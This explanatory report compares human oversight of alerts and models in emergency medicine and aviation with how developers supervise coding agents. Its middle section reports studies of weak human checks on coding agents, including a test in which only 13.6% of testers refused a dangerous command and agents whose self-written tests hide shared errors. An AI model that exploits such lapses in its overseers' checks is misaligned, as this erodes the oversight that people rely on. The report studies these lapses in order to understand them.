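# Human oversight of machine-learning decision support in time-critical medicine and aviation

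## What does it mean to oversee a model when seconds or minutes count?

Human oversight of machine-learning decision support means checking a model's outputs before acting on them, or stopping a system that acts by itself. A machine-learning model makes predictions from patterns in past data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Hospitals now use such models to flag patients who may be getting worse. Pilots and air traffic controllers have worked for decades with automatic warnings, most of them rule-based, and they face much the same problem of deciding within seconds what to do about a warning.

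The operator is the nurse, physician, pilot or controller who acts on the model's output in live work. The developer is whoever builds, tests or changes the software. A time-critical decision is one that loses much of its value, or causes harm, if it comes seconds, minutes or a few hours late.

### A sepsis flag and a traffic alert

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, where nurse Adam Hart was helping in the emergency department. The hospital's electronic system flagged an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Because early treatment is critical, the charge nurse followed protocol and told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were not working properly, and he warned that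 a routine volume of fluid could back up into her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and repeated the instruction, but Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raised the woman's blood pressure without adding fluid.

This is largely Hart's account, the hospital would not comment on the case, and nobody can know what the fluids would have done. The woman may well have had sepsis, and the flag may well have been right. Hart objected to the treatment the protocol prescribed in response to the flag.

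In the cockpit case, the crew had far less time. On the night of January 29, 2025, a regional jet flying as American Airlines flight 5342 was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington when it collided with an Army helicopter, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The jet carried the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which does not use machine learning. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, reports in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) that TCAS announced "Traffic, traffic" 19 seconds before impact. The announcement didn't give the other aircraft's position, so the pilots had to look at a display and then search a dark sky.

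The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates that a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to identify an approaching aircraft, recognise the collision course, decide, move the controls and have the aircraft respond. By that estimate, the crew had about six and a half seconds beyond that to read the display and search for the other aircraft. Flight data show a hard nose-up input just over one second before impact.

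### Four kinds of output

Decision support is software that informs or advises a person who remains responsible for the decision. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes clinical systems that apply predefined rules, and so behave predictably, from machine-learned ones, whose predictions can be hard to trace back to their inputs and may come without any estimate of confidence. A nurse can learn a rule and the kinds of patients for whom it gives wrong results, which is much harder with a model whose workings she cannot inspect.

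An alert interrupts the operator to report a condition or risk. Hart's sepsis flag and "Traffic, traffic" were both alerts. A recommendation names an action or diagnosis for the operator to consider, while an information synthesis gathers and highlights relevant facts without naming an action. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) built an information-synthesis display and a recommendation display for teams that treat badly injured children. The first collected the injuries and vital signs, marked the abnormal ones and colour-coded changes. The second added a predicted risk and a recommendation on blood transfusion and on neurosurgery. The physicians they interviewed wanted clear advice, and one of them, picturing a label of "medium risk", asked, "is it recommended, or is it not?" They also wanted room to disagree with the advice.

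A directive is an output that operators learn to follow at once unless doing so is unsafe. TCAS issues both alerts and directives, which are instructions to climb or descend. It does not issue directives close to the ground, so flight 5342, at about 450 feet, got only the alert. A United Airlines flight descending towards San Francisco in September 2024 got both. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on that flight describes a traffic alert, a small correction by the first officer, and then an immediate directive. The first officer disengaged the autopilot and pulled the nose up by about three degrees in one second. Two passengers in or near the lavatories suffered fractures, and the investigators gave the abrupt control input as the probable cause. Following a directive promptly can therefore injure people, and a pilot with a second or two to respond has little chance to weigh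 that risk.

Engineers build expectations about how pilots will respond into their calculations. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the Washington encounter for the NTSB, it assumed that pilots would not manoeuvre on an alert and would comply with a first directive after five seconds.

However, the software's label does not determine how people treat its output. In Henderson, the software produced an alert, and a protocol and a charge nurse turned it into something close to a directive, but without the exception for cases where following it is unsafe, which Hart had to supply himself.

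### The steps, and the time they take

Overseeing a single output involves several steps, and it can fail at any of them. First, the operator has to notice the output. The Army helicopter's crew had tablets with a traffic application that could have announced the jet's direction and distance 48 seconds before the collision. But the crew's helmets could not receive sound from the tablets, and other pilots in the unit told investigators that they did not watch the screens on those low routes because the flying was too demanding.

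Then the operator has to understand the output. At UC Davis Health in California, nurses tried a chest-worn sensor called BioButton that notified them of changes in vital signs without giving specifics. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, told Scientific American that she often found nothing wrong when she followed up on its alarms. The hospital dropped the device after a pilot, saying its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors.

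Whoever checks a model's output should compare it with evidence the model did not already use. Hart did this by looking at the patient. Rereading the blood pressure that triggered a flag adds little. Ziad Obermeyer, a health-policy researcher at Berkeley, points out that models mostly analyse electronic records, which leave out details such as how a patient walks or answers questions.

After the check, the operator either acts on the output or overrides it. An override is a decision to act against an output or to stop an automated action. It can require authority the operator lacks. Hart, for example, could refuse to give fluids, but a physician had to order the dopamine.

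The last step is to report a fault, so that someone can correct the system. Limongi (2026), in *Deciding with the machine*, proposes that nurses record disagreement with a score in a single click, and warns that if a hospital demands a written justification for every disagreement, agreeing takes less effort. Reporting can wait until the emergency is over, which probably also makes it the easiest step to skip.

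Everything before the report has to fit inside the time budget, the time between an output's appearance and the last moment at which action still helps. Take an invented example with a budget of 40 seconds. Noticing the output takes 5 seconds, reading it takes 5, and carrying out the action takes 15. What remains for checking is

40 − (5 + 5 + 15) = 15 seconds.

Now suppose that the only check that could expose an error, perhaps a repeat measurement or a call to a colleague, takes 60 seconds. The operator doesn't have time for it. Practice might make noticing and reading the output faster, but even if both were instant, only 25 seconds would be free. The operator can act on the unchecked output or miss the chance to act. The check would fit if the output appeared 45 seconds sooner; otherwise, someone would have to find a quicker check.

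Earlier warning is sometimes available. The NTSB simulated a newer alerting system for flight 5342 that uses the positions other aircraft broadcast. In a February statement, the NTSB (2026) reported that the system would have given a first alert 59 seconds before the collision, worded "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending", and a second at 35 seconds. The crew would have gained 40 seconds and spent less of their time working out where to look. The simulation covered only the alerts, not whether the pilots would have found the helicopter.

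Time limits are less clear in hospitals, because no one knows exactly when fluids or blood will come too late. Checking one patient also leaves less time for others. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in Modesto, California, guesses that about half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which takes nurses away from patients they already know to be at high risk.

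### Deciding by recognition

Textbook decision theory is little use to someone with 15 seconds to decide. Under the rational choice model, the decision maker lists the options, sets and weights the criteria, rates every option on every criterion, and works out which option scores best. Four options and five criteria require 20 ratings. Klein (1995), in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, argued that people such as firefighters have neither the time nor the information for this.

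For a US Army study, *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers, who had 23 years' experience on average, about difficult incidents. They identified 156 points at which an officer could have acted differently. They found signs that the officer had compared two or more options side by side at fewer than 12% of these points. At over 80%, the officer had recognised a familiar kind of situation and responded in the typical way. Nearly four in five decisions took less than a minute. Much of the deliberation came from a single fire at an oil pumping station, which burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local crews had handled.

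The researchers called their account the recognition-primed decision model. In the simplest case, the decision maker matches the scene to a known pattern, which supplies the cues to watch, a sensible goal, an expectation of what happens next and a usual action. If events don't match the expectation, the decision maker looks for another explanation that fits. A decision maker who doubts the action imagines carrying it out, adjusts it if it seems likely to fail, and drops it if adjusting does not help. The decision maker is looking for the first workable option and never has to compare them all.

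One officer in the study led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was getting very hot but was oddly quiet. He didn't know why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues inferred that he was responding to the mismatch between the heat, the quiet and the water's weak effect.

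Hart's catheter seems to be a similar detail, one that did not fit the pattern "low blood pressure, sepsis flag, give fluids". Recognizing such a mismatch is a check that a person can make in 15 seconds.

The study of officers' decisions supports only cautious conclusions. It relied on officers' memories, the interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives themselves, and the researchers did not formally test whether two coders would classify a decision the same way. They wanted to learn how officers decide, and did not measure how often the decisions were right. When Klein later reviewed 25 poor decisions, the most common cause by far was lack of experience. This is a problem for oversight of a new model, because an emergency nurse may have seen thousands of sick patients and still have hardly any experience of how the software goes wrong, especially if its wrong outputs look just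 like its right ones.

### When the check fails

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it (an error of omission). If Hart was right about the woman's kidneys, giving her the fluids because of the flag would have been an error of commission. Limongi sketches a typical error of omission, in which a novice delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because the system had raised no flag. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, warns that time pressure and heavy workloads make automation bias worse. Experimenters have tested this claim mostly on people who were not experts in the task.

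Over-reliance and under-reliance describe the operator's behavior. Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs. Mastrianni and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists struggled to tell whether a model's predictions were correct and made poor decisions when the predictions were inaccurate. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring correct outputs, as when a trauma surgeon distrusts a correct recommendation to transfuse a bleeding child and delays the transfusion.

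Alert fatigue is a decline in response after repeated exposure to alerts, especially false ones. Limongi gives the example of a ward nurse who, after weeks of false positives, reflexively dismisses her third sepsis alert of the night for a patient she considers stable. Something similar seems to have happened on a large scale with a sepsis model from Epic, a health-records company. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, an article from October 2026, reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. That figure alone is not enough to show under-reliance, since many of the alerts were false and a busy nurse may have had good reason to dismiss any one of them. Still, when staff passed over a true alert, the patient lost any benefit the warning could have brought.

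### Approving an action and supervising a system

The sepsis flag did not affect the patient's care until a person acted on it. AHRQ describes the clinician in this arrangement as the "final filter", who accepts, rejects or revises the model's output. The operator must approve each action, and if time runs out before they do, the action does not happen.

Other systems act unless someone stops them. In 2019 Challen and colleagues still treated insulin pumps and ventilators under a learning model's direct control as a future development. By early 2026 Scientific American was describing hospital systems that can adjust a patient's oxygen flow or reorder an emergency department's queue with little human input. The operator supervises such a system, and if they respond too late, the action goes ahead. A slow response therefore does most harm when the model is wrong, whereas in a system that needs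 approval it does most harm when the model is right. Supervision also depends on sustained attention, and people tend to monitor a system poorly when it rarely fails.

In December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet over Colorado, and Garmin Autoland, a conventional automation system that can land an aircraft without a pilot, activated automatically. It was the system's first activation in a real emergency. The two pilots were conscious. Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reports that they chose to monitor the system instead of disengaging it because flying conditions were complex. In AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, the aircraft's operating company called this a "conservative judgment". The aircraft landed safely. Because the system flew the approach correctly, the landing doesn't show how quickly the pilots would have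 caught a mistake.

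## How does an operator's oversight differ from a developer's?

Developers check models too, usually with more time and better tools than a nurse or pilot has. Some build the clinical and aviation models that operators later use. Others write ordinary software with coding agents, programs built on language models that write code, run commands and change files on their own. These developers have to review the agents' work, and several of the most detailed recent studies of people supervising AI are about them. A few of the results probably apply to emergency departments and cockpits, but many depend on things a programmer has and an operator doesn't, such as an undo button.

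### One bleeding model, two workflows

Bleeding in the upper digestive tract accounts for more than 400,000 emergency department visits a year in the United States. The physician's first big decision is whether the patient's risk is low enough to go home. Delay matters because patients with uncontrolled bleeding can worsen quickly and may need a transfusion or a procedure to stop it. In *Human-Algorithmic Interaction Using a Large Language Model-Augmented Artificial Intelligence Clinical Decision Support*, Rajashekar, Shin and colleagues (2024) trained a machine-learning model to estimate this risk and showed its output on a dashboard, with or without a chat assistant called GutGPT. They then ran a randomised trial in which physicians and medical students used the tools on simulated patients.

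A developer of a model like this works from the records of patients whose outcomes she already knows. She trains the model on some of the records and keeps the rest as a test set. She also chooses a threshold, the score below which the software labels a patient "very low risk". Raising it means that more patients are sent home wrongly but fewer are kept in hospital unnecessarily. No patient is waiting for her decision, so she can spend weeks studying the model's mistakes. She might find that many of the wrongly labelled patients were taking a drug that slows the pulse, which hid a sign of blood loss. She can add the drug to the model's inputs, train it again and see whether the error rate falls. If it rises, she can go back to the old version.

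The physician sees one score for one patient. He can't change the threshold or retrain the model, and he may not know which inputs it uses. If 1 in 200 patients labelled very low risk goes on to bleed badly, the developer may reasonably call the model good. But the physician can't tell from that figure whether his own patient will bleed badly, so he has to examine her, ask what drugs she takes or repeat a blood test.

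In interviews after the trial, participants described the version with the chat assistant as a kind of team member. They used it to confirm a first impression or to help with a borderline case. This is a weaker check than it feels like, because if the physician's impression and the model's score both rest on the same misleading pulse, they will agree and both be wrong. The trial used simulated patients, so it can't show how often this would happen with real patients.

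### What developers have and operators lack

The obvious difference is that an operator has less time. A programmer may have a deadline, but if she finds a bug two days late, she has usually still caught it in time to fix it. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), which covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-written code than on code written by people. An operator seldom has time for a second round of review. The crew of flight 5342 had 19 seconds between the traffic alert and the collision.

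The developer also starts the interaction by writing an instruction, which gives her something to compare the result with. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), one developer says that reviewing means looking for "the gap between my intent and the result". By contrast, a nurse receives alerts she didn't request, often while she is busy with another patient. An alert may concern a problem she didn't suspect, so she has to work out what it refers to before she can judge it.

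Some clinical tools respond only when asked a question. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026), 12 clinicians worked through written cases with language models. They wrote their own prompts but still tended to scan the answer for a single confirming cue and move on. Starting the exchange makes it easier for clinicians to check the answer, but they can still skip the check.

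A developer who dislikes a result can run the system again. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports one programmer's view that a coding agent doesn't get back on track when redirected, so it's best to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start over. A nurse can stop an infusion, but she can't take back the fluid already given. Some clinical decisions are easier to reverse. For example, a hospital can phone a patient and ask her to come back.

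The developer of the bleeding model can inspect its inputs and training data. A programmer using a coding agent, like a nurse using a risk score, usually can't look inside the model. One programmer who spoke to Dhanorkar and colleagues was "not even sure what reasoning [agents] are using". But programmers can read the code the agent writes line by line and run it, while a nurse can't check a risk score of 0.7 that way.

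Developers get more feedback than operators, and they get it sooner. A programmer can often learn within minutes that new code is broken. The AI company Anthropic puts average use of its coding agent, Claude Code, at 20 hours a week, which is plenty of time to learn where the agent tends to make mistakes. An emergency physician might send a patient home and never hear whether the patient later bled. If a nurse treats a patient because of an alert and the patient stays well, it can be impossible to tell whether the treatment worked or the alert was false.

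Operators and developers both juggle tasks, but developers choose more of theirs. Park and colleagues found that developers regard waiting as a distinct stage of the work. While one agent runs, some start another agent on a different task, and one sometimes watches YouTube. A pilot can't stop flying for a while to study a traffic display.

Operators and developers also differ in their responsibility for harm. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 programmers who use coding agents, and 46% worried that others would hold them responsible for code they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs. An operator can have the same worry about harm to a patient when using a model that somebody else built. If the bleeding model gives a wrong label and the physician sends the woman home, the discharge is his decision, and the developer may never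 hear of her.

### How programmers supervise coding agents

The amount of code that needs checking has grown very fast. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026), an article on the news site Infobae about Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, reports that the company's model Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026, while engineers increasingly "direct and review" instead of writing line by line. Over the three months to the end of September, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. In the filing, Anthropic didn't define a contribution or give the share of generated code that goes into use without human changes, the figure that would reveal most about oversight.

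To read all of that code closely, each engineer would have to read more than 45 times as much as an engineer contributed in 2024, which few people could do. In Wu and colleagues' survey from August and September 2026, 69% of programmers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the agents.

Park and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers work for about 40 minutes each on tasks from their own projects, then had them draw diagrams of how they supervise their agents. The researchers compared the diagrams with Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, which describes how people oversee systems such as aircraft autopilots and industrial robots. In his theory, the supervisor plans, instructs the system, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. The developers' process has seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach (send the agent corrections), fix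 by hand, and update the written guidance that agents will use next time.

The developers' diagrams add two stages to Sheridan's, waiting and a separate review, and both depend on the setting. Programmers can look away while the agent works because its mistakes can usually be fixed later, and they can review the code after the agent has finished because it won't change in the meantime. A pilot supervising an autopilot on final approach can do neither. The developers had seen Sheridan's stages before they drew their diagrams, which may have made the diagrams more like his, but they can't have got "wait" from him.

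Dhanorkar and colleagues had found the same lack of live monitoring a year earlier, when they interviewed 17 experienced programmers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The programmers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it and reviewed the result. They rarely watched it run, perhaps because they delegated fairly small tasks. When reviewing, some checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it, while others skimmed. They also tended to trust the agent in areas they didn't know. One programmer, who had not known the programming language Go a month before, shipped a feature in it after reading every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit".

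*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reports, from observations and a survey, that experienced developers hold coding agents to a strategic plan and keep control of the design. A developer who plans carefully can still skim the result, however. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites work by Duma and colleagues in which human involvement with agent-written changes often meant steering the agent rather than independently reviewing its code.

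How much freedom an agent gets also depends heavily on who is using it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the autonomy they granted, while differences between activities, such as testing and security work, explained only 2.1%. Hospitals and airlines leave less of this to individual preference. In Henderson, before Hart saw the patient, a protocol had already specified the response to a sepsis flag.

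### What tests and version control add

Programmers can take some shortcuts because they have tests and version control, which have no good equivalent at the bedside. A test is a short program that runs the code on a known input and compares the result with the right answer. It often takes seconds, and a programmer can repeat it after every change. Version control is software that records each change and can restore an earlier version.

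Tests only check what somebody thought to test, but several of the programmers who spoke to Dhanorkar and colleagues took a pass as proof that the code was correct. One argued that with good enough tests nobody would need to look at the code, as long as humans took full responsibility for the tests. That condition matters because if the agent writes both the code and the tests, the same misreading of the instruction can end up in both, and everything passes. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 38% of programmers said they relied on automated tests when reviewing agents' code, while 56% said they inspected diffs, which show which lines have changed.

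With version control, people can also trace a bug back to the change that introduced it. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) uses this tracing to compare changes by agents with changes by people, and the differences are mostly negligible. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tests automated reviewers on past bugs. Each reviewer got the original change and passed if the bug appeared among its top five comments. The best one, which ran on Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before accepting the change and 64.2% of those they had found only afterwards. A second, automated check can evidently catch many, though not all, of the errors that human reviewers miss.

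Such an exam would be much harder to set for sepsis alerts than for code. Anyone can rerun code to check whether it had a bug, but a patient's record doesn't show what would have happened if the nurse had ignored the alert.

Restoring old code through version control doesn't bring back a deleted customer database or recall a leaked password. For actions like these, the programmer has to decide before the agent acts, which puts her much closer to the operator's position.

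### Approving a command

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command, and the programmer approves or refuses, usually in the middle of other work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people do this. The company had an interest in the result because it was promoting an automatic check that replaces most of these requests. It hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, one request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

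About 17% of testers refused a request early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit is the natural explanation, though those who reached 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers from the start. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so engineers guarding their own systems might do better.

Anthropic also reports that real users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of Claude's proposed plans. Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate may be close to right. The gap suggests that people object more often when they have a whole plan to read, unless the plans are wrong more often than the commands.

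Programmers who review code carefully don't seem to take the same care when approving commands. Wu and colleagues asked about seven kinds of action, such as reading secret files and running destructive commands. Of the programmers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind without looking closely, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that chance could easily explain. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, approved without close review more often than other programmers for six of the seven kinds. The respondents were describing their own habits, and approving a familiar command without close review can be sensible. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that high stakes are enough to make people careful.

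Programmers who tire of a coding tool's requests for approval can turn them off, but nurses who tire of a sepsis alert usually have to keep receiving it. According to The Decoder, new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it even more autonomy.

### Operators in the design process

Operators can't change a model during a shift, so what they know about the work has to reach the developer earlier. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study in which intensive care clinicians tried out AI treatment recommendations that largely didn't match what they expected. The team then turned to other roles in which a model might be more useful.

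Sivaraman and colleagues think researchers pay too much attention to whether clinicians accept or reject an output. A clinician may follow only part of a recommendation, depending on how urgent the case is. A wrong diagnosis may still prompt a test that helps the patient, and a correct output is useless if it appears after the clinician has entered the order. A developer who looks only at test-set accuracy will miss all of this. Sivaraman and colleagues want clinicians involved throughout development, not only at the start and the end, and trying out working models trained on real data. Their position paper draws on the team's own experience and doesn't compare tools designed with clinicians against tools designed without them.

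Rahdari and colleagues tried something similar on a small scale. They held 90-minute sessions with seven clinicians, used what they learned to design 14 variations of an interface, and showed these to five more clinicians. The clinicians disliked probabilistic language and layered screens. The first objection is awkward for developers because many risk models produce probabilities, and it fits the trauma physician's question about "medium risk". Physicians who have too little say in design can also end up with too many alerts, and Rajashekar and colleagues give sepsis alerts as an example.

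Test pilots fly with new cockpit systems before airlines use them, and can report that a warning is hard to hear or a display is hard to read. But equipment that works well in one cockpit can fail in another. A pilot who tried the Army crew's tablets and helmets together would probably have noticed within minutes that the sound didn't get through.

### Engineers in a hurry, clinicians with time

Much of the contrast between operators and developers disappears when a hospital's records system fails at night. An alarm wakes the engineer on call, so she doesn't start the interaction herself, and staff need the system immediately. She may have dozens of other alarms to sort through, some of them false, and a coding agent offering a fix that she has no time to read. Unlike the physician, she can often restore yesterday's version and look for the cause later. But if the fault has been corrupting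 patient records since Monday, restoring the software won't repair the records. The studies of programmers don't cover her situation well. Park and colleagues, for example, watched people add features and fix bugs in scheduled sessions.

Plenty of clinical work is unhurried. A physician who receives a prediction of a patient's risk of dying within a year can think about it overnight, ask a colleague or order more tests, much like someone reviewing code. The time available and whether anyone can undo the action are therefore better guides than job title to how much checking is possible.

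### What not to borrow from software

Leaving a system alone and reviewing its work afterwards makes sense when the work can wait. The programming studies are not evidence that a pilot can do this with an automated landing approach, or a nurse with a pump that adjusts its own dose, because the action would take effect before they reviewed it. Developers' practice of stopping an agent and starting again doesn't transfer either, because it relies on a saved copy of the starting point.

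An operator also can't rely on tests the way a developer does. A software test runs the same code that people will later use, but the test set for the bleeding model consists of other patients, so a good result on it can't show that the score for the woman in bed six is right.

The 13.6% figure comes from Anthropic's testers judging a written command in an artificial project, so it also should not be quoted as the rate at which nurses or pilots catch errors. Operators might do better than the testers because, like Hart, they have evidence beyond the output, or worse because they have less time to look for it.

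The fall from 17% to 5% is a better candidate because it resembles the alert fatigue that hospital staff describe. Still, almost all of the testers' requests were for something harmless, whereas a clinical alert warns of possible danger, and a nurse who dismisses one may have checked the patient a minute earlier. The programmers' figures are a reason to look for a similar decline on hospital wards, but measuring it requires data from those wards.

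## How do hospital staff use alerts about patients getting worse?

Many hospitals use an early warning score, a number that helps staff see which ward patients are deteriorating and may soon need intensive care. One of the best known, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), doesn't use machine learning or require a computer. A nurse measures the patient's pulse, blood pressure, temperature, breathing rate and oxygen level, checks whether the patient is fully alert and whether they need extra oxygen, and adds up points for anything abnormal. In Britain, where doctors devised NEWS, a total of 7 or more calls for an emergency response. Machine-learned scores do a similar job with more data, often dozens of items from the electronic record, and update automatically throughout the day.

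Ward staff usually have more time to respond than pilots do, but how much depends on how ill the patient is. HealthDay's *NEWS2 Scores Can ID Patients With Suspected Sepsis Needing Timely Treatment* describes a study of patients who might have sepsis. Among those who scored 7 or more on a version of NEWS, each hour of delay was associated with a 0.5 percentage point increase in the death rate. The researchers found no such link among patients who scored below 7. A nurse can therefore spend ten minutes checking an alert with little added risk, but leaving it unread until the end of the shift could seriously harm a very sick patient.

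### From the record to the bedside

An April 2026 update from DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, describes how one such alert travels. The system covers patients on intermediate and step-down units, who need closer watching than most ward patients but not intensive care. Every 20 minutes the software takes new data from the record, and a machine-learning model estimates each patient's risk of deteriorating in the next 12 hours. If the risk is above a threshold, the software pages a nurse. At Duke University Hospital that is the charge nurse of the Patient Response Team, who isn't looking after the patient. The page gives a record number, a bed, the word "HIGH" and the time of the calculation. It gives no reason, so she has to open the chart to find out what might be wrong. (Duke plans to add some clinical context.)

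At Duke Raleigh, another hospital in the system, the nurse who gets the page reads the chart and then briefly visits the patient. If the patient is actively deteriorating, she calls the rapid response team, a group that treats emergencies on the wards, and talks to the attending physician. If she is only worried, she tells the physician on call and the bedside nurse. Either way, she puts the patient on her rounds for the next 24 hours and writes a note.

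People can stop an alert at nearly every point on this path, some of them months in advance. Whoever sets the threshold decides that staff won't be paged about patients who score below it. After each page, the software sends no more about that patient for six hours, and it sends none about patients on comfort care. The bedside nurse also has some influence, because a pulse she takes can't raise the score until she enters it. The response nurse can decide from the chart or the visit that nothing needs doing, and if she thinks the patient needs treatment, the physician can disagree and order none. Any one of these people can stop an alert, whether it is false or true, so a true alert leads to treatment only if none of them stops it.

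The six-hour silence after each page also carries a risk. If a nurse gets a page at 7 a.m. and finds the patient stable, but the patient gets worse at 9, the next page can't come before 1 p.m., so the nurse has to notice the change on rounds. But without some silence, the pages would pile up. By mid-April the system at Duke University Hospital had sent 3,966 pages about 1,437 hospital stays, so nearly two thirds were repeats about a patient the team had already been paged about. DIHI puts the load at 8.7 pages a day, although the total works out at about 12 a day since the launch in May 2025. The silence used to last four hours, and lengthening it may have lowered the daily number.

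At Stanford, more people share the decision. When a patient's chance of deteriorating within 6 to 18 hours goes above 20%, an alert goes to the bedside nurse and the junior physicians at the same time. The bedside nurse and a second nurse assess the patient and decide whether the alert is valid. Before anyone dismisses the alert, the bedside nurse and physicians are supposed to talk through a short script covering the nurse's concerns, the likely cause and what to do.

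### What a threshold costs

At a third Duke hospital, the team ran the model for three months before launch and compared its 119 alerts with what happened to the patients. They plan to set the alert thresholds partly by how many patients the nurses have time to see, which makes this a staffing decision as well as a medical one.

Of 1,000 patients, suppose 20 will deteriorate. A model has 80% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 80% of the patients who will deteriorate, and 90% specificity, meaning that it correctly leaves alone 90% of those who won't. It flags 16 of the 20. It also flags 10% of the other 980, which makes 98 false alerts. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is

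16 ÷ (16 + 98) = 14%.

A nurse who follows up seven of these alerts will find, on average, one patient who is getting worse. The model isn't especially bad, but stable patients outnumber deteriorating ones 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among stable patients produces many false alerts.

Now suppose the hospital raises the threshold, so that sensitivity falls to 60% and specificity rises to 95%.

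| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorating patients flagged | 16 | 12 |
| Deteriorating patients missed | 4 | 8 |
| False alerts | 98 | 49 |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 20% |

The higher threshold produces 53 fewer alerts but misses four more patients. At 15 minutes per check, catching those four patients with the lower threshold takes about 13 more hours of nursing time, or a little over three hours each. Many hospitals would spend that time if they had enough nurses, but they may not have enough on a Sunday night.

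Statisticians put the trade-off into one number, net benefit, which subtracts a penalty for false alerts from the number of true ones:

net benefit = true alerts − (false alerts × weight).

The weight given to a false alert depends on how many false alerts staff would accept to find one more patient who is getting worse. If they would accept 19, each false alert counts for 1/19 of a true one, and the lower threshold scores higher, with 10.8 per 1,000 patients compared with 9.4. If they would accept only nine, the higher threshold scores higher, with 6.6 compared with 5.1. The model is the same in both cases, so a hospital can't determine the right threshold from the model's accuracy.

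Repeated scoring increases the number of false alerts. A score that updates every 15 minutes gives each patient 96 chances a day to set off an alert. If each calculation had only a 0.1% chance of a false alert, and the errors were independent, about 9% of stable patients would set one off each day. Errors aren't independent, since a patient's score at 3:15 is usually close to the one at 3:00. Even so, specificity per calculation is very different from specificity per patient. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* criticises studies of these models for incomplete validation, which in many studies was done only per patient.

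### Sepsis Watch, Epic and TREWS

Duke had earlier sent automatic NEWS alerts to its ward nurses. By DIHI's account, the alerts failed to reduce deaths or unexpected transfers to intensive care, and they wore the nurses out. A later Duke system, Sepsis Watch, started in the emergency department in 2018 and used a deep-learning model to predict sepsis within four hours of its onset. Duke gave these alerts to rapid response nurses in another part of the hospital, who watched a list of patients on a tablet, looked up the chart of anyone at high risk and telephoned the emergency physician.

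Elish and Watkins studied these calls in *Repairing Innovation* (2020), using interviews and observation. Nurses phoned busy physicians, often ones they hardly knew, about patients the physicians had seen and the nurses hadn't. The nurses learned when to call and how to phrase their concerns, and they looked for details in the chart that would make the call worth the physician's time. This work was not part of the software. A study of this kind can't establish how many errors the nurses caught, but it shows that someone had to turn a risk score into a message a physician would listen to. Hospitals can easily leave that work out of their staffing plans.

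The Epic Sepsis Model spread much further, because Epic sells the records software that many hospitals already use. In 2021 Wong and colleagues published an outside test of it, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, covering 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them. At the threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Its positive predictive value was 12%, close to that in the invented example, but its sensitivity was 33% instead of 80%. Staff would have had to handle almost 7,000 flagged stays to get warnings about 843 sepsis cases, many of which they had already recognised. Only 183 of the flagged sepsis patients, or 7% of everyone with sepsis, had not received timely antibiotics.

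Wong and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.63. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Other hospitals measured AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 with the same model.

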